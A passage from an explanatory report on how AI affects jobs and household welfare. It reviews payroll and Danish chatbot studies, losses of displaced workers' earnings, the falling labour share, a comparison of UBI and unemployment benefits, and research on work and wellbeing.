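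The pandemic explanation is that firms hired too many office workers in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level. A correction for overhiring should have stopped there. Still, other researchers have found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, so it is risky to treat its release as the start of the decline.

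Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that the link between AI exposure and hiring of young workers mostly disappears once they account for how many of an occupation's jobs can be done from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to ADP's records, the link with AI got stronger and the one with remote work vanished. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, so the answer depends on the dataset, and nobody has yet explained why. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a gap in jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so remote work and offshoring are unlikely to explain everything.

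Adjusting for education weakens the result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap of 18 percentage points falls to 9. In a sample of firms that goes back only to 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which could be chance. AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of the effect of AI. But if graduates had problems unrelated to AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

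The ADP firms may also not be typical of the economy as a whole. At those firms, young people's employment grew about 13 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large national Census Bureau survey, the difference was about 2 points, and the margin of error includes zero.

| Difference between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25, 2022–2024 | ADP | National survey |
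|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give very similar results for the private office jobs at the centre of the debate. They differ on schools, hospitals and government, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than others. Part of the difference comes from the Census Bureau's changes to how it estimates immigration. Without the survey's weights, the overall gap doubles to about 5 points. It would still be a mistake to apply the 19 per cent figure to every young worker in the country, because ADP's sample has few very small firms and some of the missing recruits may be working for new businesses outside it.

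Official employment records offer some support. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, finds a similar pattern by age and industry. It also finds that fewer young people were entering jobs and that interest rates played only a limited role.

### What happened at Danish firms that adopted chatbots

The American study ranks occupations by what AI could do in them. It doesn't identify which firms actually use AI, because ADP's records are anonymous. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) gets this information by surveying workers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 Danish workers to answer a survey about chatbots. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including office clerks, accountants, customer support staff and software developers. About 25,000 replied each time. Statistics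 Denmark then linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

By then, about 43 per cent of employers encouraged staff to use chatbots and only 6 per cent banned them. Among workers whose employer encouraged use, provided its own chatbot and offered training, 93 per cent had tried a chatbot at work and 28 per cent used one every day.

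Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 per cent more than similar workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to. They already earned more before ChatGPT existed, so the gap alone doesn't show that chatbots raise pay. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares how the two groups' earnings changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the encouraged users earned 9 per cent more both before and after the release, the estimated effect is zero.

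The estimated effects of chatbots on earnings and recorded hours are close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. This holds even for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved over an hour a day. Almost 98 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. Total hours changed about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at other workplaces, and the estimates again rule out differences larger than 2 per cent.

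Most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, which helps explain how a tool can be useful without changing anyone's hours. Users were also more likely to have changed occupations, often to a better-paid one, but too few had done so to raise average earnings.

| | US payroll study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Period after ChatGPT's release | To June 2026 | To December 2024 |
| Workers | All occupations, by age | 11 highly exposed occupations |
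| Comparison | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones | Chatbot users and workplaces with others in the same occupation |
| Main measure | Number of jobs | Earnings and hours |
| Result | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, none for experienced workers | No average effect above 2% |

The studies appear to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Average earnings in Denmark could stay flat while young Americans struggled to find work, and the American study finds little change in pay or in older workers' employment. Early-career employment has also fallen in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support.

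The studies disagree about the cause. If chatbots had reduced the need for junior staff, workplaces that adopted them should have cut back on junior staff more than workplaces that didn't. Humlum and Vestergaard find no such difference, and can rule out a fall of more than a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at adopting workplaces. Even if all of those workplaces had the largest fall the data allow, chatbots would explain about 0.14 percentage points of a national decline of about 0.6 points, or less than a quarter.

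The two studies may disagree because AI was too weak to replace junior staff in 2024 and has since become good enough. The Danish data end before AI agents were in wide use, and encouraging staff to draft emails with a chatbot is different from automating a help desk. But timing can explain only part of the disagreement. At the ADP firms, about two-thirds of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations had already opened by 2024, a period in which the Danish study finds no effect of adoption.

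Firms may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it. Adopters and non-adopters would then cut back alike, and the Danish method would miss the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this, and add that the wider economy could also affect both groups. If the wider economy is responsible, the early part of the American gap was not due to AI either.

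Other studies of adoption have had mixed results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) use American CVs and job advertisements and find fewer people entering junior roles. However, they count a firm as an adopter if it advertises for generative AI skills, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this captures the use of everyday tools like chatbots. Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most had adopted AI but saw little effect on their employment. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell most in the states where people use Claude most, but those states differ in many other ways.

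The fall in junior hiring looks real, at least in private office work. AI probably explains some of the fall since 2024, but the evidence that it caused the falls in 2022 and 2023 is weak. Repeating the Danish study with records from 2025 and 2026 would be a good test. If AI has begun to replace junior staff, workplaces that have adopted it should now be hiring fewer of them than those that haven't.

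### Missing white-collar jobs and new vacancies

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their earlier growth had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise the report in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people who were never hired, a pattern also seen in the ADP data. RAISE US aims to help workers retrain for an economy with AI and is backed by about two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026).

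The 1.5 million shortfall is the difference between the roughly 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States and the 33.4 million or so there would be if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Nobody knows whether it would have. The recorded fall since April 2023 is less than half as large as the shortfall, so much of the estimate depends on how the trend line is drawn. Starting the line in 2010, after the financial crisis, could give a quite different result.

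The report cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The ADP study's evidence against these explanations does not easily apply here, because it compares young workers in different occupations, while the 1.5 million shortfall covers workers of every age. Experienced workers in exposed jobs have done well in the ADP data. If AI caused most of a shortfall this large, the losses must have occurred mainly at firms outside the ADP sample or been very large among young workers.

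The report's figures on job advertisements are more relevant. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the whole economy, the share was almost unchanged. The decline is modest, but it is in the industries where an effect of AI should appear.

Vacancies then rose in some of the same industries. American employers had 214,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September, which raised the rate of openings to its highest since May 2024. Irwin reports that finance and insurance added 162,000 openings and professional and business services added 108,000. These two gains exceed the national increase, so openings elsewhere must have fallen by about 56,000.

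That rise in vacancies is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is steadily eliminating demand for office workers. But employers may not fill those vacancies, and the overall hiring rate did not change in October. The figures also don't separate senior posts from trainee ones, so firms may want experienced staff and not beginners. AI may even inflate the number of vacancies by making advertisements easier to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that employers then post more jobs they have less intention of filling. Several more months of rising vacancies, followed by rising hiring, would be much better evidence of a recovery.

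### Layoff announcements and jobs abroad

Newspapers often report how many layoffs employers have blamed on AI. These counts are weak evidence of AI's effect on employment because they record the reasons companies give, not what would have happened without AI. A company that hired too many people in 2021 may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient through AI. Another that has automated its billing department may call the cuts a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. Since the counts can include layoffs that AI didn't cause and miss some that it did, we can't assume that the total is always too high or always too low.

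Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its layoffs. Suppose a software company lets 200 support staff go in a year when sales have fallen, interest on its debts has gone up and a new chatbot handles a third of its customers' questions. All three contributed, and the company might have kept everyone if any one of them had been absent. A count of layoffs caused by AI has to include all 200 or none of them. If sales fell because customers now use AI instead of the company's product, AI also contributed through the lost sales, which an announcement about the chatbot would not capture.

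The larger problem with counting AI layoffs is that employers in the ADP records adjusted by hiring less, and companies do not announce that they recruited fewer trainees. The count could therefore stay near zero while junior jobs disappeared. It could also rise without any increase in total layoffs, if employers began citing AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Comparing layoff rates between exposed and other workers is more informative than relying on the reasons employers give. Hyman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison using unemployment insurance claims in California and, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs. This differs from the ADP result, which showed no rise in departures. It may mean that employers have begun displacing existing staff in California, which has an unusually large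 technology industry.

None of these records would show what happens to call centres and back offices in India and the Philippines, which do much routine knowledge work for foreign companies. If an American insurer automates calls that a contractor in Manila used to answer, the insurer's own payroll stays the same. American employment figures could therefore look reassuring while AI displaced many of the people who do America's routine office work. The customer service representatives in the ADP sample hold jobs that American firms kept at home, perhaps often because the calls were harder to outsource, so their experience may be a poor guide to what happens to workers overseas.

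## What automation does to disposable income

Employment figures don't measure how much households can spend. Automation affects spending power first through pay and hours, then through profits, then through taxes and public payments, and finally through prices. A household can lose spending power through one of these and gain it through another.

Suppose an insurer pays its claims clerks $1 million a year and replaces them with software that costs $300,000 a year. The clerks lose $1 million a year, less whatever they earn in new jobs. The software company receives $300,000, some of which goes to its own staff and suppliers. The insurer saves $700,000, which it can keep as profit if it has few rivals. Strong competition would force it to pass the saving on to policyholders through lower premiums.

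| Link | Who gains | Who loses or misses out |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and hours | Staff whose remaining tasks need more expertise | Displaced clerks, and applicants whom the insurer no longer hires |
| Profits | Owners of the insurer and the software company | Households that own no shares |
| Taxes and public payments | Clerks who qualify for benefits | Clerks who don't qualify, and the taxpayers who fund the benefits |
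| Prices | Policyholders, if premiums fall | People who buy little insurance |

*Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) describes similar extremes for the AI industry. If many suppliers compete, AI becomes a cheap commodity and the gains spread widely, but if a few firms dominate, most of the returns may go to their owners. Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, does not predict which will happen.

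### How much displaced workers lose

Pay has changed little so far for people who stayed in jobs exposed to automation. Losing a job reduces income much more, and the best evidence on how much comes from mass layoffs. Workers let go in a mass layoff are less likely to have been dismissed for poor performance, so economists can more safely compare them with similar workers who kept their jobs.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, linked workers' quarterly earnings to information about their employers. Long-serving workers who left distressed firms lost an average of 25 per cent of their annual earnings over the long term. Their earnings had started to fall before they left. The losses occurred across many industries and were substantial even for workers who found jobs at similar firms.

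Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, followed workers for longer, using US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They added up the earnings that men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, discounting later losses by 5 per cent a year:

total loss = sum, for t = 1 to 20, of (earnings lost in year t) / 1.05^t

The average loss was 1.4 years of former earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For a customer service representative on the 2024 median pay of $42,830, that would be about $60,000 or $120,000. The smaller total is equivalent to losing about 11 per cent of former pay a year for 20 years, and the larger one to losing about 22 per cent. American unemployment was 4 per cent in November 2026, so the smaller figure is the better guide for now, but it would not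 be if AI displaced a great many people at once.

These averages don't apply to everyone. NBER's *Recessions and the Cost of Job Loss* notes that they cover men under 50 with at least three years in their jobs. Many clerks are women, and some have been in their jobs for only a few months. A mass layoff can also flood a local job market in a way that a gradual reduction in office staff does not.

Much of the earnings loss from displacement comes after people return to work. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018) used records from Washington State to separate changes in hours from changes in hourly pay. Workers displaced in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 lost earnings mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. Losing the pay premium of a generous employer explains only 17 per cent of the fall.

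According to Fortune (2026), Goldman Sachs researchers tracked more than 20,000 Americans in two generations and identified the occupations with the steepest technology-driven declines in each decade since 1980. People displaced from those occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Over ten years, their real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. About half of the shortfall therefore seems to come from losing a job at all, and the rest from losing one in a declining occupation.

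There is less evidence on people displaced by current AI, and existing studies cover who is at risk more than how much they lose. The payroll records showed experienced workers doing well, but The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early* describes research by Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College which found that workers aged 55 and over in exposed occupations have been leaving work at higher rates since ChatGPT's release. The increase has been into unemployment, not retirement, and older people find it harder to return to work. Brookings cites a finding that people aged 55 to 64 who lost jobs in the Great Recession were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work afterwards than those aged 35 to 44.

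Savings also matter, since people who have them can hold out for a suitable job. Lawyers and filing clerks may be exposed to similar software but have very different savings. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) combined savings and other characteristics into an index of how well workers in each occupation could cope with displacement. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of all workers in the sample, were in highly exposed occupations with low capacity to adapt.

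Training may recover some of the lost income. In a study of displaced job trainees reported by Harvard University (2025), earnings rose after training for people from both more and less exposed occupations. Customer service representatives and office clerks were among the most common exposed workers. People who enrol in training may be unusually determined, though, so others might gain less.

The layoff studies all leave out young people whom employers never hired, because these people have no former wage against which to measure a loss.

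### Profits and the falling labour share

American workers now receive a smaller share of business output than at any time since records began in 1947. In the latest official figures, pay and benefits made up 52.8 percent of value added in nonfarm businesses (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). Nordqvist (2026) reported 52.9 percent in August in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*.

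A broader measure has also fallen. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) cites Commerce Department figures for pay and benefits as a share of all income from domestic production. On this measure, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The two percentages have different denominators, so the three-point gap between them is not a one-quarter fall.

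Hourly pay can rise even when the labour share falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the labour share had stayed the same over that year, hourly pay could have grown by about 2.1 per cent after adjusting for the prices businesses charge. If the share had dropped by one percentage point, from 53.8 to 52.8 per cent, pay would have grown by only about 0.2 per cent, and nearly all of the gain from higher productivity would have gone to profits and other capital income.

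This decline began two decades before ChatGPT. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Barr said that the share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The fall sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. Part of it comes from changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital, but a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. Barr listed three explanations from research: technology that reduces demand for workers, industries with fewer competitors, and workers' weaker bargaining power.

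AI could have contributed to the steep recent fall in the labour share, since the timing fits. But payroll records show total employment still growing in the most exposed occupations, which makes it seem unlikely that AI has already displaced enough people to move the national figure. AI might also lower the labour share without displacing anybody. If chipmakers with high profits and few staff grow faster than other companies, the average share falls even though nobody's pay has changed. Nobody has yet separated these effects, so the record low can't be treated as a measure of automation by AI.

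Higher profits matter more for inequality because share ownership is uneven. According to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (Liverance, 2026), the top 10 per cent of American households own 88 per cent of the shares that households hold outside retirement accounts. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) puts the holdings of the next 40 per cent at 11.6 per cent in early 2026, down from a peak of 21.2 per cent in 2002. That leaves about 1 per cent, at most, for the poorer half of households.

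*Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026) gives the typical direct holding as $30,000. If those shares returned 10 per cent in a good year, their owner would make $3,000, about four weeks' pay for a customer service representative. Pension savings spread the gains to somewhat more people, but a displaced clerk of 35 can't easily draw on a pension.

The falling labour share has not yet made the typical American family poorer. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) shows that median family income rose by 7 per cent after inflation between the two surveys, while mean income fell by 6 per cent. Incomes rose modestly among poorer families and fell among richer ones. Each survey covers income from the previous year, so the comparison is between 2021 and 2024. Share prices boomed in 2021, which probably inflated top incomes that year.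 The figures are also before tax and predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are weak evidence of the effects of automation in 2026.

Even so, EconoTimes reports that 31 per cent of people in a separate 2025 survey did not have the cash for an emergency expense of $500 or more. Fed Communities' *Economic Well-Being of US Households in 2025* reports that 16 per cent had not paid all of their bills in the previous month. For these households, a few weeks between the last pay packet and the first benefit payment can mean missed rent.

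### One clerk in four situations

Public payments can replace part of a lost wage, but how much depends on where people live and how long they are out of work. A customer service representative who lives alone in Texas and earns the 2024 median of $42,830 could receive $428 a week in unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. Texas has no state income tax. It sets the weekly benefit at one twenty-fifth of earnings in the claimant's best recent quarter, up to a maximum that this worker does not reach.

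The table gives monthly amounts to the nearest $10. Each month's tax is calculated under 2026 federal rules as if that month's situation lasted all year. The UBI is $12,000 a year, tax-free.

| | In work | On unemployment insurance | After benefits end | After benefits end, with a UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market income | $3,570 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Unemployment insurance | $0 | $1,850 | $0 | $0 |
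| UBI | $0 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Direct taxes | −$520 | −$50 | $0 | $0 |
| Disposable income | $3,050 | $1,800 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Share of income in work | 100% | 59% | 0% | 33% |

Unemployment insurance replaces $1,800 of the clerk's former monthly take-home pay of $3,050, but only for six months. The UBI pays $1,000 a month with no time limit. If the clerk received both during the first six months, the payments would replace 92 per cent of take-home pay. Once insurance ends, the clerk would have $2,050 a month less than before. The UBI alone comes to $12,000 a year, which is below the official poverty guideline for one person ($15,650 in 2025).

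The clerk might also get food assistance, worth up to about $300 a month. Federal rules generally limit it to three months in three years for adults under 65 who have no dependants and are not working or training for at least 80 hours a month. The table leaves out the loss of health insurance, which many Americans get through their employer.

In the last column, the UBI starts only after the job has ended, to show how much of the loss $1,000 would cover. If the UBI were already in place, losing the job would still cut disposable income by $3,050, from $4,050 to $1,000, before counting any taxes that pay for the UBI. A UBI raises the lowest income a person can have, but it does not insure against the loss of wages.

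A UBI covers the long-term losses that Davis and von Wachter measured better than unemployment insurance does. If the clerk finds a new job that pays 11 per cent less, the loss is about $4,700 a year before tax. Unemployment insurance stops when the new job starts, whereas a UBI of $12,000 would still more than cover the loss several years later. The same payment is too small for a clerk in the seventh month without work.

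### Gaps in unemployment insurance, and a German comparison

The same clerk would receive much less in Florida, where the maximum benefit is $275 a week and usually lasts 12 weeks when unemployment is low. That comes to about $1,190 a month, or 39 per cent of former take-home pay. Total benefits for the same job loss can therefore be $11,128 in one state and $3,300 in another.

Many people whom automation leaves without work do not qualify for unemployment insurance. American states pay regular benefits only to people who have recently earned enough as employees and lost their jobs through no fault of their own. That excludes graduates who have never had a job and most self-employed people, such as a freelance translator whose clients have switched to AI. If AI mainly reduces hiring, as the payroll records suggest, unemployment insurance was not designed to help the people AI hurts most.

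Germany has stronger unemployment insurance. It replaces about 60 per cent of net pay, usually for 12 months and for up to 24 months for older workers. A clerk who lives alone, takes home €2,000 a month and has paid into the system for at least two years would receive €1,200 a month. When the insurance runs out, a means-tested benefit pays €563 a month plus reasonable rent and heating. If rent and heating cost €500, the clerk would receive €1,063 a month.

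| | In work | On insurance | After insurance ends | UBI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German clerk, monthly | €2,000 | €1,200 | €1,063 | €660 |
| Share of income in work | 100% | 60% | 53% | 33% |

In the last column, the German clerk receives a UBI worth the same share of take-home pay as in Texas. If the UBI replaced the means-tested benefit, the clerk would be about €400 a month worse off. If the means-tested benefit remained and counted the UBI as income, the total would stay at €1,063, but €660 of it would no longer depend on looking for work or having few savings. A UBI of this size would therefore do far more for a long-term unemployed clerk's income in Texas than in Germany.

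### Whether cheaper services make up for lower wages

Some people expect AI to make services so cheap that households can live well on lower wages. The argument has three premises: AI lowers production costs, companies pass the savings on to customers, and the things that get cheaper make up a large part of what people buy. The first is true of many office services. The second depends on competition, as in the insurer example. The third is the weakest for people on low incomes.

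If a share s of a household's spending goes on things whose prices fall by a fraction d, its cost of living falls by roughly

s × d

If a household spends a tenth of its budget on services that AI can provide, such as entertainment, software and tax advice, and their prices halve, its cost of living falls by 5 per cent. Even if these services became free, it would fall by only 10 per cent, not quite enough to offset an 11 per cent pay cut.

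According to the US government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, the poorest fifth of American households spend roughly 40 per cent of their budgets on housing, 15 per cent on food and 10 per cent on health care. AI has done little to make any of these cheaper. Language models can draft leases and plan meals, but this doesn't add homes or lower food prices. AI has also done little to reduce the price of childcare and care for elderly people, which consist mostly of time spent with a person.

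Housing, food and care do include some office work that AI can reduce, such as screening tenants, managing supermarket stock and billing insurers. Suppose paperwork makes up a tenth of the cost in all three areas, AI halves it and customers get the whole saving. Since these areas take up two-thirds of the budget, the cost of living falls by about another 3 per cent, for a total of about 8 per cent. An employed nurse would notice the difference, but it would do very little for a clerk who has lost their wage.

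Even that calculation overstates the likely savings on rent. Where homes are scarce, rent depends mainly on what tenants can pay, so a landlord who spends less on administration has little reason to charge less. Care could become cheaper if many displaced clerks looked for work as carers, because the competition would lower carers' wages. Families paying for care would then gain at the expense of some of the lowest-paid workers.

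Some benefits of AI do not appear in household budgets. A tenant who could never afford a lawyer can now get free help understanding an eviction notice. This help does not show up as a saving in a price index because the tenant was not paying for legal advice before. It improves the tenant's standard of living but does not provide any more money for rent.

So far, the overall cost of living has risen. The Federal Reserve's family finances report puts consumer price inflation at an average of 3.6 per cent a year between the 2022 and 2025 surveys. Fed Communities reports that 58 per cent of adults in 2025 said price changes over the past year had made their finances worse, down from 65 per cent in 2023. Prices might have risen even faster without AI, but a household on a lower wage still has to pay them. The argument that automation lowers living costs would be much stronger if AI and robots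 made it cheap to build homes and grow food, although land in popular cities would remain scarce.

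## What people gain and lose when routine work disappears

Work affects people's lives beyond their finances, and there are two opposed claims about how automation changes those effects. One is that automation frees people from dull tasks, so they can spend the time on something better. The other is that it takes away the structure, status and company that people get from a job, can't easily get elsewhere, and would miss even if somebody replaced their pay.

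Automation can relieve people of tedium when it takes over some of their tasks, but it can also deprive them of structure and status when it eliminates their jobs. If software does a claims clerk's data entry, the clerk loses a chore but keeps the colleagues, the working day and the job title. If it does the rest of the work too, the clerk loses those as well.

In *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), Change Research asked American voters how people should earn a living and find purpose as AI does more of the work. One Democrat wanted people "free to pursue passion projects" on a basic income. A Republican who had worked in a trade for 40 years found great reward in "coming home tired from a good productive day's work".

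### When a task goes and the job stays

Losing a tedious task improves a job only if something better fills the time. In the Danish chatbot study, most users who saved time spent it on other tasks, which could have been more interesting or just as tedious.

Experiments with early AI tools found some benefits. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let half use ChatGPT. That half took about 40 per cent less time, wrote better and were more satisfied with the tasks. But employees who finish early usually get more work, while people in an experiment can stop.

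*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) reports a trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI assistant for email, meetings and documents. Those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the mix of tasks in their jobs did not detectably change.

Work can also become more intense. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who received a tool that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. Their conversations were probably more pleasant, but the agents had more of them.

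A system that answers the easy calls by itself may have a different effect. Suppose an agent takes 40 simple calls a day at five minutes each and 10 difficult ones at 20 minutes each. If a chatbot takes all the simple calls, the agent has time for 20 difficult ones. The job is less repetitive, but the agent deals with twice as many distressed or angry people and no longer has easy calls in between. Some agents would prefer this and others would find it exhausting. All three studies used tools that helped a worker, so they provide little evidence about jobs in which AI agents do most of the routine work and people handle the rest.

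### Whether many office jobs are pointless

The anthropologist David Graeber argued in *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) that a large and growing share of jobs are so pointless that even the people doing them can't justify their existence. If he was right, the loss of many office jobs would be easy to accept. He thought these jobs were most common in finance, law, marketing and administration, and that they damaged people's mental health. His main evidence for how common they are was a poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world.

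Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested Graeber's claims about useless jobs using a survey of working conditions across the European Union. They counted a job as useless if the employee reported "rarely" or "never" having "the feeling of doing useful work". Only 4.8 per cent of employees gave those answers in 2015, down from 7.2 per cent in 2005. Graeber had expected the share to be at least 20 per cent and rising rapidly.

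| Occupation, EU, 2015 | Rarely or never feel their work is useful |
|---|---|
| Legal, social and cultural professionals | 1.3% |
| General and keyboard clerks | 2.8% |
| Customer services clerks | 6.1% |
| Numerical and material recording clerks | 7.2% |
| Cleaners and helpers | 8.1% |
| Refuse workers and other elementary workers | 9.7% |
| Labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport | 15.2% |

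The ranking is nearly the reverse of Graeber's, since he considered cleaners and refuse collectors obviously useful and corporate lawyers obviously not. He held that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs have value, so a survey of workers is a fair test by his own standard, though he could object that a clerk may feel useful to an employer while doing nothing for society. The survey counts anyone who "sometimes" feels useful as having a useful job, while the poll Graeber relied on used a much stricter threshold. But a stricter one would not explain why the share fell over ten years or why labourers come out worse than lawyers.

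Graeber was right that feeling one's work is useless goes with poor wellbeing. British workers who felt this scored 49 out of 100 on a standard wellbeing index, compared with 65 for those who felt their work was useful. The survey can't show which causes which, because depression may also make people think less of their work. Soffia and colleagues suspect that bad management is often to blame. If so, automating a dull task would do little for a clerk who feels useless because a supervisor ignores them.

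These results weaken the argument that automating clerical work mostly removes jobs people would be glad to lose, since a clerk can find data entry dull and still think it needs doing.

### What a job provides besides pay

The best-known account of what people lose with a job comes from the social psychologist Marie Jahoda. In the early 1930s she studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large employer, a textile factory, had closed. The villagers had unlimited free time but got little from it. She later wrote that unemployed people ["become disheartened, lose their self-respect and their sense of time"], as *Heterogeneities in the latent functions of employment* quotes her.

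Jahoda called earning a living the manifest function of work, because it is the reason people give for having a job. She then named five latent functions, which nobody takes a job to get:

- **Time structure:** work divides up the day, the week and the year.
- **Social contact:** it brings people together with others outside their family.
- **Collective purpose:** it makes them part of something larger than their own lives.
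- **Status:** it gives them a recognised place in society.
- **Activity:** it makes them do things when they might otherwise stay idle.

Hobbies and volunteering can supply some of these benefits, but Jahoda thought only employment supplied all of them reliably. The psychologist David Fryer argued instead that unemployed people suffer mainly because lack of money stops them from planning and controlling their lives.

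Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, combined 106 studies to test Jahoda's theory. The gaps in the table are in standard deviations, where by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The last column shows how strongly each function predicts mental health when the other functions and money are held constant.

| Function | Gap between employed and unemployed | Gap between employed and retired | Separate link with mental health |
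|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Time structure | 0.59 | No clear gap | 0.15 |
| Activity | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Collective purpose | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Social contact | 0.39 | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Of the six factors, money had the strongest separate link to mental health, at 0.20, so Jahoda and Fryer were both partly right. Together, the six account for 19 per cent of the differences in people's mental health.

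The results give less support to the idea that people mainly miss the social contact. Retired people report far less social contact and activity than employed people, but these two functions of work have little independent connection with mental health. Unemployed people lack status, which retired people mostly keep. The figures are correlations, though, and low mood could itself make people feel that their days lack structure or that others look down on them.

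### How much unemployment harms wellbeing

Studies that follow the same people over time give better evidence of whether unemployment lowers wellbeing. Gedikli, Miraglia and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between unemployment and wellbeing*, combined 29 such studies and found that unemployed people's wellbeing was 0.32 standard deviations lower than that of employed people. If wellbeing follows a bell curve, this puts the typical unemployed person at about the 37th percentile of employed people. For people out of work for more than a year or two, the gap was 0.76 standard deviations, or about the 22nd percentile.

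Some of the gap exists because unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed. Gedikli and colleagues found effects in both directions, and the effect of poor wellbeing on later unemployment was stronger. This could inflate the long-term figure in particular, since people in poor mental health may take longer to find work.

Other reviews suggest a smaller effect. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment* puts the increase in symptoms at 0.19 standard deviations and finds that symptoms fall by a similar amount once people return to work, but rates the certainty of this evidence as low. Picchio and Ubaldi (2022), in *Unemployment and Health*, also found a small average harm. They detected publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results, in some of the study designs economists trust most.

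Unemployment seems to affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel from hour to hour. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites evidence that employed and unemployed people have about the same average mood during the day. Many people don't enjoy working, and the unemployed spend more of the day on leisure. People who lose their jobs therefore do gain some freedom from tedium, but they are still less satisfied with their lives.

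### Deaths after mass layoffs

Losing a stable job can also shorten people's lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked the earnings records of men in Pennsylvania to death records up to 2006. The men had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. The researchers counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's workforce had fallen by at least 30 per cent from its peak.

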